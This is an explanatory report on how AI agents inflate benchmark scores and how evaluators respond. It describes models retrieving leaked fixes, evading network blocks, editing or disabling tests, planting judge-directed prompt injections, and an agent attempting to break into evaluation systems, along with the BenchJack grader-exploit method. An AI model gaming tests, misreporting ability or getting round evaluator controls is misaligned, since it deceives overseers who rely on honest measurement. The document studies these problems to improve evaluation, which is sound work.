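Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix for many tasks that it could also solve by itself. Its score of 87.1 percent means that it solved about 637 tasks, and it retrieved the fix for 63 percent of them, or about 401. If it had been unable to solve any of those 401 by itself, its score would have fallen to about 32 percent. Its score fell by only 14 points, or about 103 tasks. So if it still solved all the tasks it had originally solved without retrieval, it also solved roughly three quarters of the 401 when it had to work without the fix.

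That estimate is rough, because results vary between runs and Opus 4.8 may have remembered some of the fixes from training. The restrictions also block legitimate help, such as online documentation, which could account for part of the drop in score. That effect is probably small, at least for similar models, because Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point on either benchmark under the same restrictions.

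Other teams found similar effects. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a leading model copied solutions word for word from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, or about two thirds. The 114 lost tasks equal 15.6 points on the 731-task benchmark, close to Cursor's 14.1. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* also describes *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a separate repair of the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, who blocked code-hosting sites and hid leaked test files. After these changes, 186 of one model's passes became failures and only 15 failures became passes. Chance alone would have produced roughly equal numbers of each. The correction was smaller for the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 on SWE-bench. Researchers found that it had copied answers from the version history in 24.4 percent of its runs, and correcting for this lowered its score from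 81.4 to 76.2 percent.

Cursor has a commercial interest in its result, because it promotes its own benchmark, CursorBench, which uses private code and becomes more attractive when people doubt public benchmarks. But Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, and Cursor says it doesn't consider the model's standard score there reliable. A better reason to believe the size of the effect is that the other two SWE-Bench Pro results agree with Cursor's.

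Cursor's 63 percent and CAISI's 0.1 percent measure different things. Cursor counts every success that involved retrieval, even if the model could have succeeded without it, while CAISI divides its confirmed cases by all runs. But differences between the models are probably the main reason for the gap, since Opus 4.8 benefited a great deal from open access and Opus 4.6 barely did.

Newer models don't always retrieve more answers, though. With the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs on SWE-Bench Pro V2, and downloaded the task's own project in 25. The prompt matters too. Jain notes that attempts to retrieve answers increased when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping. A retrieval rate measured in one set-up may therefore not apply to the same model in another company's scaffold.

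### Scaffolds that supply the answer

In the cases so far, the agent searched for the answer, but the company that builds the scaffold can also put the answer where the model will read it. A score from such a scaffold is weak evidence of the model's ability, even if the model did nothing unusual.

Stein and colleagues used Meerkat, their tool for auditing large collections of transcripts, to find an example on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard. A reviewer that reads transcripts one at a time may miss a pattern across many of them. Meerkat groups similar transcripts, then has an agent compare the groups and investigate the suspicious ones.

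The researchers applied it to 364 transcripts from ForgeCode, which was in first place with 81.8 percent in March 2026. ForgeCode's scaffold gave the model a file called `AGENTS.md`, a common name for a file of instructions for coding agents. For two tasks, the file clearly contained the exact answers. For one of them, it included a note that an earlier run had scored zero because it wrote the wrong name in the results file, along with the name that the grader checked for. The agent copied that name, then checked its answer against `AGENTS.md`.

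To estimate the effect, Stein and colleagues replaced the result of every run that mentioned the file with the result of the next-best entry that used the same model. ForgeCode's score fell to 71.7 percent and its rank to fourteenth. This estimate may overstate the effect, since such a file can also contain legitimate advice, and the researchers found exact answers for only two tasks.

Stein and colleagues accuse the developer of secretly supplying the answers. According to Terminal-Bench, however, ForgeCode's agent writes the file at the start of each run, and in several cases it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in the file. Ordinary web research doesn't easily explain the note about an earlier run that scored zero, but the complete files aren't public, so outsiders can't determine where the answers came from.

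Terminal-Bench removed two other entries from its leaderboard that broke the rules more plainly. OpenBlock stored encrypted solutions inside its agent, OB-1, and later apologized publicly. QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, uploaded the folder of tests for each task, which the company called an accident.

Terminal-Bench then announced new rules. Entrants must submit a transcript of every successful run, and a judge model checks the transcripts. A run scores zero if the agent exploited a loophole, such as finding the solution online. Terminal-Bench takes down the whole entry if the entrant changed the test in its own favor or gave its agent information about specific tasks. Entrants can challenge a decision, and Terminal-Bench promised to publish the judge so that they can check their own runs before submitting them.

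These rules depend on complete transcripts. The judge can detect an answer that appears in the transcript but may miss one that the scaffold adds outside it. To catch such answers, Terminal-Bench relies on automatic configuration checks and reports from other users.

### Agents that keep looking

Poolside, a company that trains coding models, found the problem by accident. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes how the SWE-Bench Pro score of a model in training rose by 20 percent over a weekend, to about 64 percent. That score would have put the model first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Its scores on other benchmarks hadn't risen as much, so the team suspected cheating and read the transcripts.

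The model had been searching the version history. In one task, it searched the descriptions of all commits for the name of a function it had to change, found the later fix and displayed it in full. Poolside removed the later commits and found the same weakness in several related benchmarks. The model then tried to download the projects from GitHub. When Poolside blocked GitHub, agents tried web archives, other code-hosting sites and package registries, although some of these attempts failed.

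The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, found the same two leaks in SWE-Bench Pro. CAIS blocked five GitHub addresses and moved the version history to a hidden folder elsewhere on the machine, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Both measures leave gaps, since Poolside's agents went to other websites and an agent that searches the whole disk might find the hidden folder. CAIS acknowledges that more capable models may get around its fixes.

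Gui tested whether models still look for answers when there are none to find. The 20 tasks came from three large open-source projects, including Linux, and belonged to a private collection that shared no tasks with the well-known benchmarks. Gui blocked the network, removed all later commits and allowed the agents only to read files and propose a plan. Each model attempted each task three times.

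All eight models in the main comparison searched for the answer on some tasks, most often on difficult ones. They tried to download the projects' current code, searched Git's storage for deleted commits and scanned the disk for another copy of the code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote during one run that the task looked like "a benchmark setup" and that the fix might still be in the history. Gui didn't count reading the project's ordinary history or remembering a fix from training as cheating.

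Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui reported separately as a baseline, showed almost none of this behavior. It searched the installed packages on one task, but that task involved a software build fault, so the search was probably legitimate. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem, but Cursor's results for the same model contradict this. The results may differ because of the prompts or the effort setting, or because Gui's agents couldn't edit or test anything. Sixty clean runs in one scaffold don't show that a model will behave the same way in another.

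Gui believes that reinforcement learning teaches models to search for answers. If a training environment contains the fix, a model that copies it passes the tests and receives the same reward as one that solves the problem. This explanation is plausible, but Gui observed only finished models, not their training.

### What closing the leaks costs

The simplest remedy is to disconnect the agent from the internet. CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline. SWE-Bench Pro V2 lets the agent's machine reach only the server that runs the model. It also turns off search tools that the scaffold runs on other machines, because an agent could use them to reach the web even when its own machine is offline. Google's Gemini disguised one request for outside code as traffic to the model server, but the block stopped it.

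Running tests offline also removes legitimate help. On hacking challenges, CAISI saw agents consult software documentation and use FactorDB, a public database of factored numbers that helps with code-breaking. Some tasks can't run offline, such as a Terminal-Bench task that requires a YouTube video. CAISI therefore lets agents in its cyber tests install software and visit approved sites.

Limiting an agent to a list of approved sites prevents it from looking up the answer only if none of those sites contains it. In CAISI's SWE-bench tests, o3 used an ordinary package manager to install the newest version of a project and read the repaired code. Cursor's restricted test still allows access to package registries, so agents may be able to do the same there. Jain calls the control "best-effort", so even the restricted score of 73.0 percent may include some retrieved answers.

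Removing the version history has a similar drawback. Programmers read old commits to learn why a piece of code exists, and an agent that uses them well is more useful. Evaluators can avoid most of this problem by deleting only the commits made after the task begins, as Poolside did. Cursor's method of replacing the whole history is safer because it leaves nothing to recover, but it also removes the earlier commits that an agent could legitimately use.

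Evaluators can also leave internet access on and tell the agent what it may not look up. Poolside added an instruction not to use online solutions or copy from other parts of the version history, which reduced but didn't eliminate cheating by its most cheating-prone model. CAISI found that it had never told agents not to look up Cybench walkthroughs. It also found that its CVE-Bench rule was too broad, because it forbade looking up any additional information, although human security researchers routinely download a program's source code. The new rule lets agents look up the source code but not detailed analyses of the flaw.

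If the rules aren't enforced, the test will favor models that ignore them. Evaluators can enforce them by reviewing transcripts, without taking any tools away. AISI's *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that the institute increasingly uses transcript analysis alongside its pass rates. Reviewers still have to judge unclear cases. In one Terminal-Bench task about computer graphics, Poolside's agent found a well-known program online that solved a similar problem and used it for inspiration. Adams and colleagues decline to call this cheating, since relating a new problem to a solved one is an important part of programming.

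Terminal-Bench scores every retrieved solution as zero, which discourages cheating but underestimates ability. Under that rule, Opus 4.8 would have scored about 32 percent in Cursor's standard test, although it scored 73.0 percent without access to most of the leaks. To measure what a model can do on its own, an evaluator has to rerun the task with the answer inaccessible.

A programmer with a new bug can search the whole web but won't find a finished fix for it. Tests based on old public bugs can't fully reproduce this, because an agent with web access can find the fix as well as the documentation. Cursor therefore prefers tests built from unpublished code, which let evaluators leave the agent's normal tools on. Evaluators still have to check the environment for leftover answers, because even in a private test an agent can read one in a forgotten configuration file.

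## How agents exploit the grader

An agent may be able to pass without doing the task, even when it can't access any copy of the answer. Most graders are programs that check for particular signs of success, and an agent can sometimes produce those signs directly.

### Why a grader is only a proxy

An evaluator uses the login task to find out whether an agent can repair software, but has to infer this from two failed logins.

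*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for a grader's result to show whether an agent has the ability being tested. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has that ability. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task.

τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, failed the first condition. Some of its airline tasks are impossible on purpose, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognize this and refuse. But the grader also accepted an empty reply. An agent that always returned nothing passed 38 percent of the airline tasks, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35 percent.

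SWE-bench Verified fails the second condition because a wrong repair can pass its tests. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that found such repairs on 5.2 percent of the tasks and concluded that 24 percent of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong. An agent can pass this way without gaming the tests, for example by missing a rare case that they don't cover.

Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular agent benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100 percent without completing any of the jobs. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its random test inputs missed errors.

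### Eight kinds of flaw

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews known cases of grader gaming and sorts their causes into eight classes. The examples below come from benchmarks for programming (SWE-bench Verified and FrontierSWE), web browsing (WebArena), network management (NetArena), machine learning (MLE-bench) and mixed tasks (AgentBench).

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Example |
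|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share a machine or a program | On SWE-bench Verified, a settings file that the agent leaves behind can change the test results |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers | NetArena's public files include 5,000 questions with their answers |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs something the agent wrote as part of itself | AgentBench's grader can run a database answer as code instead of reading it as text |
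| Prompt injection | A judge model follows instructions inside the answer | A WebArena answer can include a note telling the judge to mark it correct |
| Weak string matching | The grader looks only for certain words or numbers | A WebArena answer that lists every number up to 999 will contain the right one |
| Evaluation logic gaps | The grader leaves out a check that matters | MLE-bench doesn't record a failure when a faulty submission crashes its grader |
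| Trusting untrusted output | The grader accepts evidence that the agent could have forged | FrontierSWE takes the score from a file that the agent can write |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't require | AgentBench's database program can control the machine that hosts it |

Some of these flaws do little harm alone but can be serious together. Internet access doesn't help an agent cheat if there is nothing useful online, and control over the host machine matters mainly when another flaw lets the agent use it. As an example of combined flaws, an agent on AgentBench whose answer runs as code could use the database program's permissions to take over the host.

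### BenchJack, an automated auditor

An expert can check a benchmark for these flaws by hand, but must repeat the work for every new benchmark and every revision. Wang and colleagues therefore built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent through an audit. They used Anthropic's Claude Code as the agent.

BenchJack first reads the benchmark's published code. It finds the programs that start a run and calculate the score, lists every task, and maps the places where something the agent controls reaches the grader. It then looks for each of the eight flaws and records where each one appears, how serious it is and which tasks it affects. Conventional code-scanning tools help it find flaws that follow a fixed pattern, such as a command that runs text as code.

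Finally, BenchJack builds an exploit and runs it. A claim that a flaw exists is hard to verify, but it is easy to check whether a program that does none of the tasks gets a high score. The exploit must start the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run. BenchJack revises the exploit until it follows these rules and passes as many tasks as possible.

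Wang and colleagues applied BenchJack to ten benchmarks with about 8,600 tasks in total, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. It reported 219 flaws and produced a working exploit for every benchmark. On nine of the ten, the exploit got a near-perfect score without solving any tasks. AgentBench's tasks are too varied for one exploit to pass them all, but the exploit still passed all of its database tasks.

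Most of the 219 flaws affected either one task or a whole benchmark, and the benchmark-wide flaws produced the near-perfect scores. Isolation failures and forgeable evidence were the most common benchmark-wide flaws, and each was a main flaw in four of the ten benchmarks. An agent can exploit such a flaw without attempting the tasks, so making the tasks harder wouldn't prevent it.

A Berkeley team had published a similar audit of eight benchmarks a month earlier. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the team's program scored 100 percent on six of them, about 98 percent on GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 73 percent on OSWorld, which tests the use of desktop software. BenchJack later scored more than 90 percent on OSWorld, so an audit that finds few exploits may have missed some that a better audit would find.

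### Repairing the flaws

Wang and colleagues also used BenchJack to improve benchmarks. A second coding agent receives the exploit and the list of flaws, then changes the benchmark's code to block them. BenchJack attacks the repaired version, and the two repeat these steps until BenchJack finds no working exploit or the remaining flaws would require redesigning the benchmark.

One round of repairs stopped almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones when it searched again. Counting these, the repairs had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly exploitable. Small changes rarely protect a grader that runs in the same environment as the agent's work, because the agent can usually find another way to reach it.

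The other four benchmarks, AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro, had better designs. Over three rounds of attack and repair, the share of tasks that BenchJack could exploit fell from nearly all to less than 10 percent, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Another attacker might still find exploits that BenchJack missed, because the same kind of agent did both the attacking and the repairing.

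### Whether models use these flaws

BenchJack shows that an agent could get a near-perfect score on SWE-bench Verified by cheating, but not that any model on the leaderboard did. BenchJack was told to look for exploits and could study the whole benchmark beforehand, while a tested agent is told to fix a bug and may never see the grader. Some exploits would also depend on a careless set-up. In one WebArena exploit, a stand-in model answered for both the agent and the judge. An evaluator could prevent this by running the judge separately.

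In transcripts of five models on SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found successful grader gaming in 0.2 percent of runs. All of it came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which gamed the grader on 5 of 498 tasks, or 1 percent. In one task, a check in the program failed when two sets of data overlapped. The bug report suggested removing the duplicates, but o4-mini disabled the check. In other cases it added special code for the situations in the tests.

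Many other attempts failed. All five models edited test files on at least one task, which had no effect because SWE-bench restores those files before grading. BenchJack's exploit uses a new file that the restoration doesn't cover. OpenAI's o3 similarly added a file that changes how Python starts, to make the tests load a newer copy of the code, but this never worked. On Cybench, all 14 models that CAISI checked tried to guess a flag, and none succeeded, presumably because the flags are too long and arbitrary to guess.

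Agents may need time to discover a flaw. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in text games so that a program could detect with certainty when a model used one. In one experiment, models played ten games of Wordle in a row. They had a memory of earlier games and could access a hidden copy of the solution. Those that cheated often did so only after several wins and losses. Two of the five models, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5, never cheated in this game. An evaluation that clears an agent's memory after each task may therefore miss cheating that would appear in longer use.

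### Hiding the grader from the agent

An evaluator can hide the grader from the agent during a run, from the public, or from both. SWE-bench Verified normally hides its tests from the agent during a run, but the tests are public.

In 2025, METR tested agents on some tasks where they could see how their score would be calculated. In one, from a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench, the agent had to make a training program run faster while producing almost the same model. The scoring program was on the agent's machine. An agent could get an excellent score by copying the finished reference model instead of running the training.

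METR reported that models cheated on this task almost every time, according to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a small independent replication. In the replication, o3 cheated in all ten runs. Telling it not to copy the reference model made no difference. Warning it that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced cheating to three runs in ten, but o3 went back to cheating when the request was reworded to sound like a message from a colleague. Ten runs are enough to show that the warning probably helped, but too few to show by how much. The replication used a language model to classify runs as cheating.

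That task is an extreme case, chosen because METR had found so much cheating on it. Wang and colleagues cite METR for an overall cheating rate above 30 percent for o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but don't specify the tasks. To learn whether hiding the grader reduces cheating, an evaluator needs to give the same models the same tasks twice, once with the grader visible and once with it hidden.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured cheating by giving agents tasks that nobody can complete honestly. They changed the tests of 349 SWE-bench Verified tasks to contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might say that a function should return 4, while the test passes only if it returns 5. They told agents to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so an agent that passed had almost certainly cheated.

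In the main experiment, agents could read and edit the tests. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks when Zhong and colleagues changed one expected answer, and 54 percent when they added a check that contradicted an existing one. Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, such as an object that compares as equal to anything, or code that counts how often a test has called it and changes its output accordingly.

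When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero. But the agents also did worse on the original tasks, probably because agents, like programmers, use tests to check their work. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored their scores on those tasks. It also stopped the cheating method Claude Opus 4.1 used most, but an agent could still write code tailored to the tests.

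The fall to near zero is unsurprising, because an agent that can't see a test has almost no way of knowing that the test requires 5 when the instructions say 4. It would fail even if it tried to cheat. The experiment shows that these particular tricks depend on knowledge of the tests, but not that an agent stops looking for other ways to pass when the tests are hidden.

Changing the instructions also greatly reduced cheating by at least some models. On a set of shorter programming problems, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 to 1 percent, but o3 still cheated 33 percent of the time. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory checks, Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and ask for human help. This cut GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Neither measure requires the evaluator to hide anything.

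Hidden tests can also help to catch cheating after the fact. If a repair passes the tests that the agent saw but fails hidden tests of the same kind, the agent may have written code just to pass the visible ones. *EvilGenie* (2025) tested this method and found that the hidden tests caught little that a language model reading the agent's work hadn't already caught. That judge was very good at recognizing clear cases, but judges do worse on harder ones. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, judge models caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on short programming problems but only 42 to 65 percent on the SWE-bench tasks. One judge accepted an agent's explanation that it had kept an old setting for "backward compatibility", although the task was to replace that setting.

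The newest models in ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out in August 2025. More recent evidence, from 2026, comes from AISI's cyber evaluations. All five models that AISI analyzed tried to cheat, at rates from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The attempts included searching for answers online, attacking other systems, and probing the evaluation software for the solution. AISI didn't compare visible with hidden graders, so its figures can't confirm or refute the ImpossibleBench result.

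Hiding a grader may not stop an agent from trying to reach it. In one AISI evaluation, a setup error made a task impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. Cheating also seriously affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

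It isn't clear whether cheating will get worse as models improve. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. AISI found no clear trend among its five models and thinks how a developer trains a model matters as much as the model's ability. Even if more capable models cheat at the same rate, they may find exploits that evaluators are less likely to notice.

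### A partly private test with the same problem

CAISI's version of CVE-Bench shows how agents can game a grader when some of the tasks are secret. To prove that it has exploited the intended flaw, the agent has to cause a certain effect, such as creating a file on the target server or making the server stop responding. The grader checks for that effect but not how the agent caused it.

In one task, GPT-4o had to send a specially designed request that would trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader recorded a success. Flooding is a real attack, but it requires much less skill than using the intended flaw, and it would work on many servers that don't have the flaw. Counting it as a success therefore overstates the model's ability to exploit known flaws.

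Successes of this kind account for the 4.8 percent rate CAISI found on CVE-Bench, 24 times the rate of grader gaming on the fully public SWE-bench Verified. CVE-Bench had only 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes in a few of them. CAISI's figure combines public and private tasks, so we can't tell from it which kind is easier to exploit. But the agents didn't need to read the grader or remember anything about it, because they had to know what effect to cause in order to attempt the task, and crashing a server is an obvious way to make it stop responding.

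Secrecy makes it harder for agents to write code for particular test cases or to forge a score in the format the grader expects, but it helps little when the task itself suggests the shortcut, as in CVE-Bench. In SWE-bench, o4-mini passed hidden tests by disabling a check, because removing the code that raises an error is a natural thing to try even without knowing the tests.

### What outsiders do with a published grader

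Publishing a grader makes it easier to exploit. BenchJack needs access to a benchmark's code. Wang and colleagues have released BenchJack, so a developer who wants a higher score could use it to find an exploit. Training in a published environment with a flawed grader can also reward such exploits, as it can reward copying a leaked fix.

But outsiders also found the flaws described above because they could read the code. Zhu and colleagues used what they learned to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers task validity, outcome validity and the reporting of results. When they applied it to CVE-Bench, the changes removed 33 percentage points of overstated performance, and cybersecurity experts confirmed the result. CVE-Bench's developers then used the checklist to close loopholes that agents had used, in a new release described in *CVE-Bench v2.0*. CAISI plans to adopt those repairs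 in its own partly private version, which will become more reliable because the public version was open to inspection.

Wang and colleagues offer a second list, the Agent-Eval Checklist, with 30 yes-or-no questions about a benchmark's security. Evaluators should run the grader on a separate machine from the agent, never run the agent's answers as code, and give the agent only the permissions it needs. They should also test every task with an agent that does nothing and investigate any task on which it scores above zero. This check takes little effort and would have exposed the problem with τ-bench.

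A private evaluator can follow both checklists and run BenchJack on its own code, but outsiders can't verify that it has. It could reduce this problem by publishing its grading software while keeping the tasks and answers secret. The flaws that gave BenchJack its near-perfect scores were mostly in software shared by all of a benchmark's tasks, so outsiders could find many such flaws without seeing the tasks. They would still miss a flaw like the one in CVE-Bench, which can be found only by comparing what a task is meant to test with what its grader accepts.

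## How hidden task sets are built, and how they lose their value

Many evaluators publish a few practice tasks to show developers what an agent will receive and how it should respond, but report scores only on hidden tasks. This works as long as the hidden tasks stay secret, which is hard to ensure because a model has to read a task to attempt it.

### Practice tasks and test tasks

The ARC Prize Foundation divides ARC-AGI-3, its newest benchmark, into 25 public environments, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for its prize competition. Each environment is a small game on a grid of colored cells, and the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC-AGI-2, the previous version, had 120 tasks in each hidden set, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

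The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains how its staff build an environment. A designer writes a description for colleagues to review, then builds a prototype. Software plays the prototype at random to check that luck completes a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Ten members of the public then play it without instructions at a test center in San Francisco, and the foundation keeps the environment only if at least two of them complete every level. The 135 environments therefore needed at least 1,350 human attempts, not counting attempts at environments that failed and went back to their designers.

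Designers also have to make the environments different from each other. They test this by asking whether one program could solve two environments while being at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the environments are probably too similar.

The foundation made the hidden environments unlike the public ones because it believes developers trained models on puzzles similar to those in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. In those benchmarks, a model sees a few pairs of colored grids and has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, the hidden tasks would be mostly familiar, even if none of them had leaked.

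The foundation's evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt showed the grids as numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor any colors. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colors ARC-AGI uses, so the model was almost certainly trained on ARC material. But the public tasks use the same colors, so this doesn't show that a hidden task leaked, or how much that training raised the score.

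Before ARC-AGI-3, the foundation published roughly ten tasks for each private one, and entrants could train on the public tasks. The 25 public environments of ARC-AGI-3 are only a demonstration, and the foundation never lists scores from them on its official leaderboard. To show how little such scores mean, it released a program that gets 100 percent on all 25 by replaying human moves.

### What OpenAI could see of FrontierMath

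FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organization. A model can run Python code while it works, and a program checks its answer. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024. Soon afterwards OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved just over 25 percent of the problems, while other leading models had managed less than 2 percent, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch disclosed only after this that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

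OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It had the statements and solutions for all of them except a planned holdout set of 50, for which it would get only the statements. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it couldn't show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

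Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing it earlier. Epoch later said that although it had needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, it could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was paying.

Besiroglu also said, in a reply reproduced in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Outsiders can't check whether a company keeps such a promise. A company that does keep it can still use the problems to choose between versions of a model, which also inflates the score. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported o3's result accurately,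 but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on the holdout.

Epoch later added harder problems, called Tier 4, and held some of those back as well. By the release of GPT-5.4 in 2026, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 and to 28 of the 48 in Tier 4. The figures in the table come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

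| Model | Problems | Score where OpenAI has the solutions | Score on the holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

If OpenAI's models had memorized solutions, they should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has. GPT-5.4 Pro did so only in Tiers 1–3, and that 10-point difference could easily be chance because its standard error is about 7.5 points. Epoch found no evidence of overfitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's results.

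That is a fair summary, but the comparison can't rule out a moderate benefit from memorization, because the Tier 4 holdout may contain easier problems, which could hide it. Running other companies' models on both groups of problems would help show whether the holdout is easier, because those companies have never had OpenAI's access to the solutions.

### Each test of a closed model exposes the tasks

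To test a closed model, the evaluator has to send each finished task to the model's developer. Truong and colleagues compare this with the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Students remember little of the exam and rarely share it widely, but an AI company's servers receive the full text of every question and can log it. The logged text may end up in training data.

Agent tests expose more to the developer than ordinary questions do. The tools usually run on the evaluator's machine, but the model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer receives every file the agent opens and every tool result. After a coding task, a log could contain large parts of the project, the agent's fix and the output of any tests it ran. The grader's verdict stays with the evaluator, but a developer that has the task doesn't need the official solution, because its engineers or a better model could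 produce one.

Technical trouble can increase the exposure of hidden tasks. When Epoch couldn't get GPT-5.2 Pro to run reliably through its normal software, its staff entered the Tier 4 problems on the ChatGPT website by hand. The text of the 20 held-out problems therefore reached OpenAI's servers, although the solutions didn't.

To limit the exposure of its tasks, the ARC Prize Foundation requires zero-data-retention agreements, restricts the number of models it tests, and requires commercial services to have more than $10 million in monthly revenue. It also keeps web search off because a model's search queries could reveal a task. These precautions lower the risk, but nobody outside a developer can inspect its servers to confirm that it deleted the tasks.

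Sometimes a developer won't agree to delete them. In 2026 Anthropic required everyone who used Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and the model's responses for 30 days. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the foundation declined to run its hidden tasks on those terms. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that the foundation later reported scores of around 20 percent on ARC-AGI-3 for Anthropic's "Fable-class" models, so the two sides presumably reached an agreement.

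None of this is necessary when a model has open weights. The evaluator can download the model, disconnect the machine and run the tasks without showing them to anyone. An evaluator could test DeepSeek V4 Pro this way on a hidden benchmark such as CAISI's PortBench, but would need enough hardware for a very large model and staff who can run it properly. Otherwise, the evaluator has to rent the model from a hosting company, which then sees the tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation uses hosting companies when the creator of an open model doesn't offer its own service.

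NIST has long tested face recognition in a similar way. Companies submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on images that it keeps secret even after the test. Doing the same with closed language models would require developers to hand over their weights, which are among their most valuable assets.

The ARC Prize competition works this way with small models. Entrants submit a program, and the organizers run it. According to the published rules (ARC Prize, 2025), the leaderboard during the contest used semi-private tasks. The organizers used the fully private set only once, after the contest had closed, so entrants couldn't improve their programs by submitting repeatedly against it. Teams also had to publish their code before they received their score on that set. But each entry could use only about $50 of computing. The winning team's model scored 24 percent and had 4 billion parameters,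 far fewer than leading models have. The foundation's best-protected tasks therefore provide no information about the closed models that most people want to know about.

### How evaluators notice that a set is wearing out

The foundation tracks the difference between public and semi-private scores to detect leaks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so overfitting should raise those scores more. If the semi-private scores rise to match the public ones, the semi-private tasks may have leaked.

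The foundation can interpret that difference only if it knows how hard the two sets are, and its published statements on this conflict. The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes the public environments as "intentionally easier", while the foundation's testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. The policy is newer, since it discusses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so later results may have changed the foundation's view. The check could also miss a leak that raises a score by 10 points, because the foundation accepts an outside submission's ARC-AGI-3 score if the results on the two sets are within 15 points of each other. For ARC-AGI-2, where the sets are closer in difficulty, the limit is 3 points.

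A hidden task can also lose its value without leaking. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that Epoch had kept secret and no model had solved before, apparently because it found a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the paper.

Models may also become good enough to solve the tasks. When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5 percent, but Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent that July. The foundation plans a new version of ARC-AGI about once a year, partly because the hidden sets become more exposed over time.

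### Fresh tasks, generated tasks and secure hardware

According to a description of a discussion event at ICLR, a machine learning conference, contamination becomes "impossible by design" if evaluators never publish their tasks and keep refreshing them. That is true of a task no model has attempted, provided its solution isn't already public. Once a closed model has been tested on the task, whether contamination is possible depends on what the developer does with its logs.

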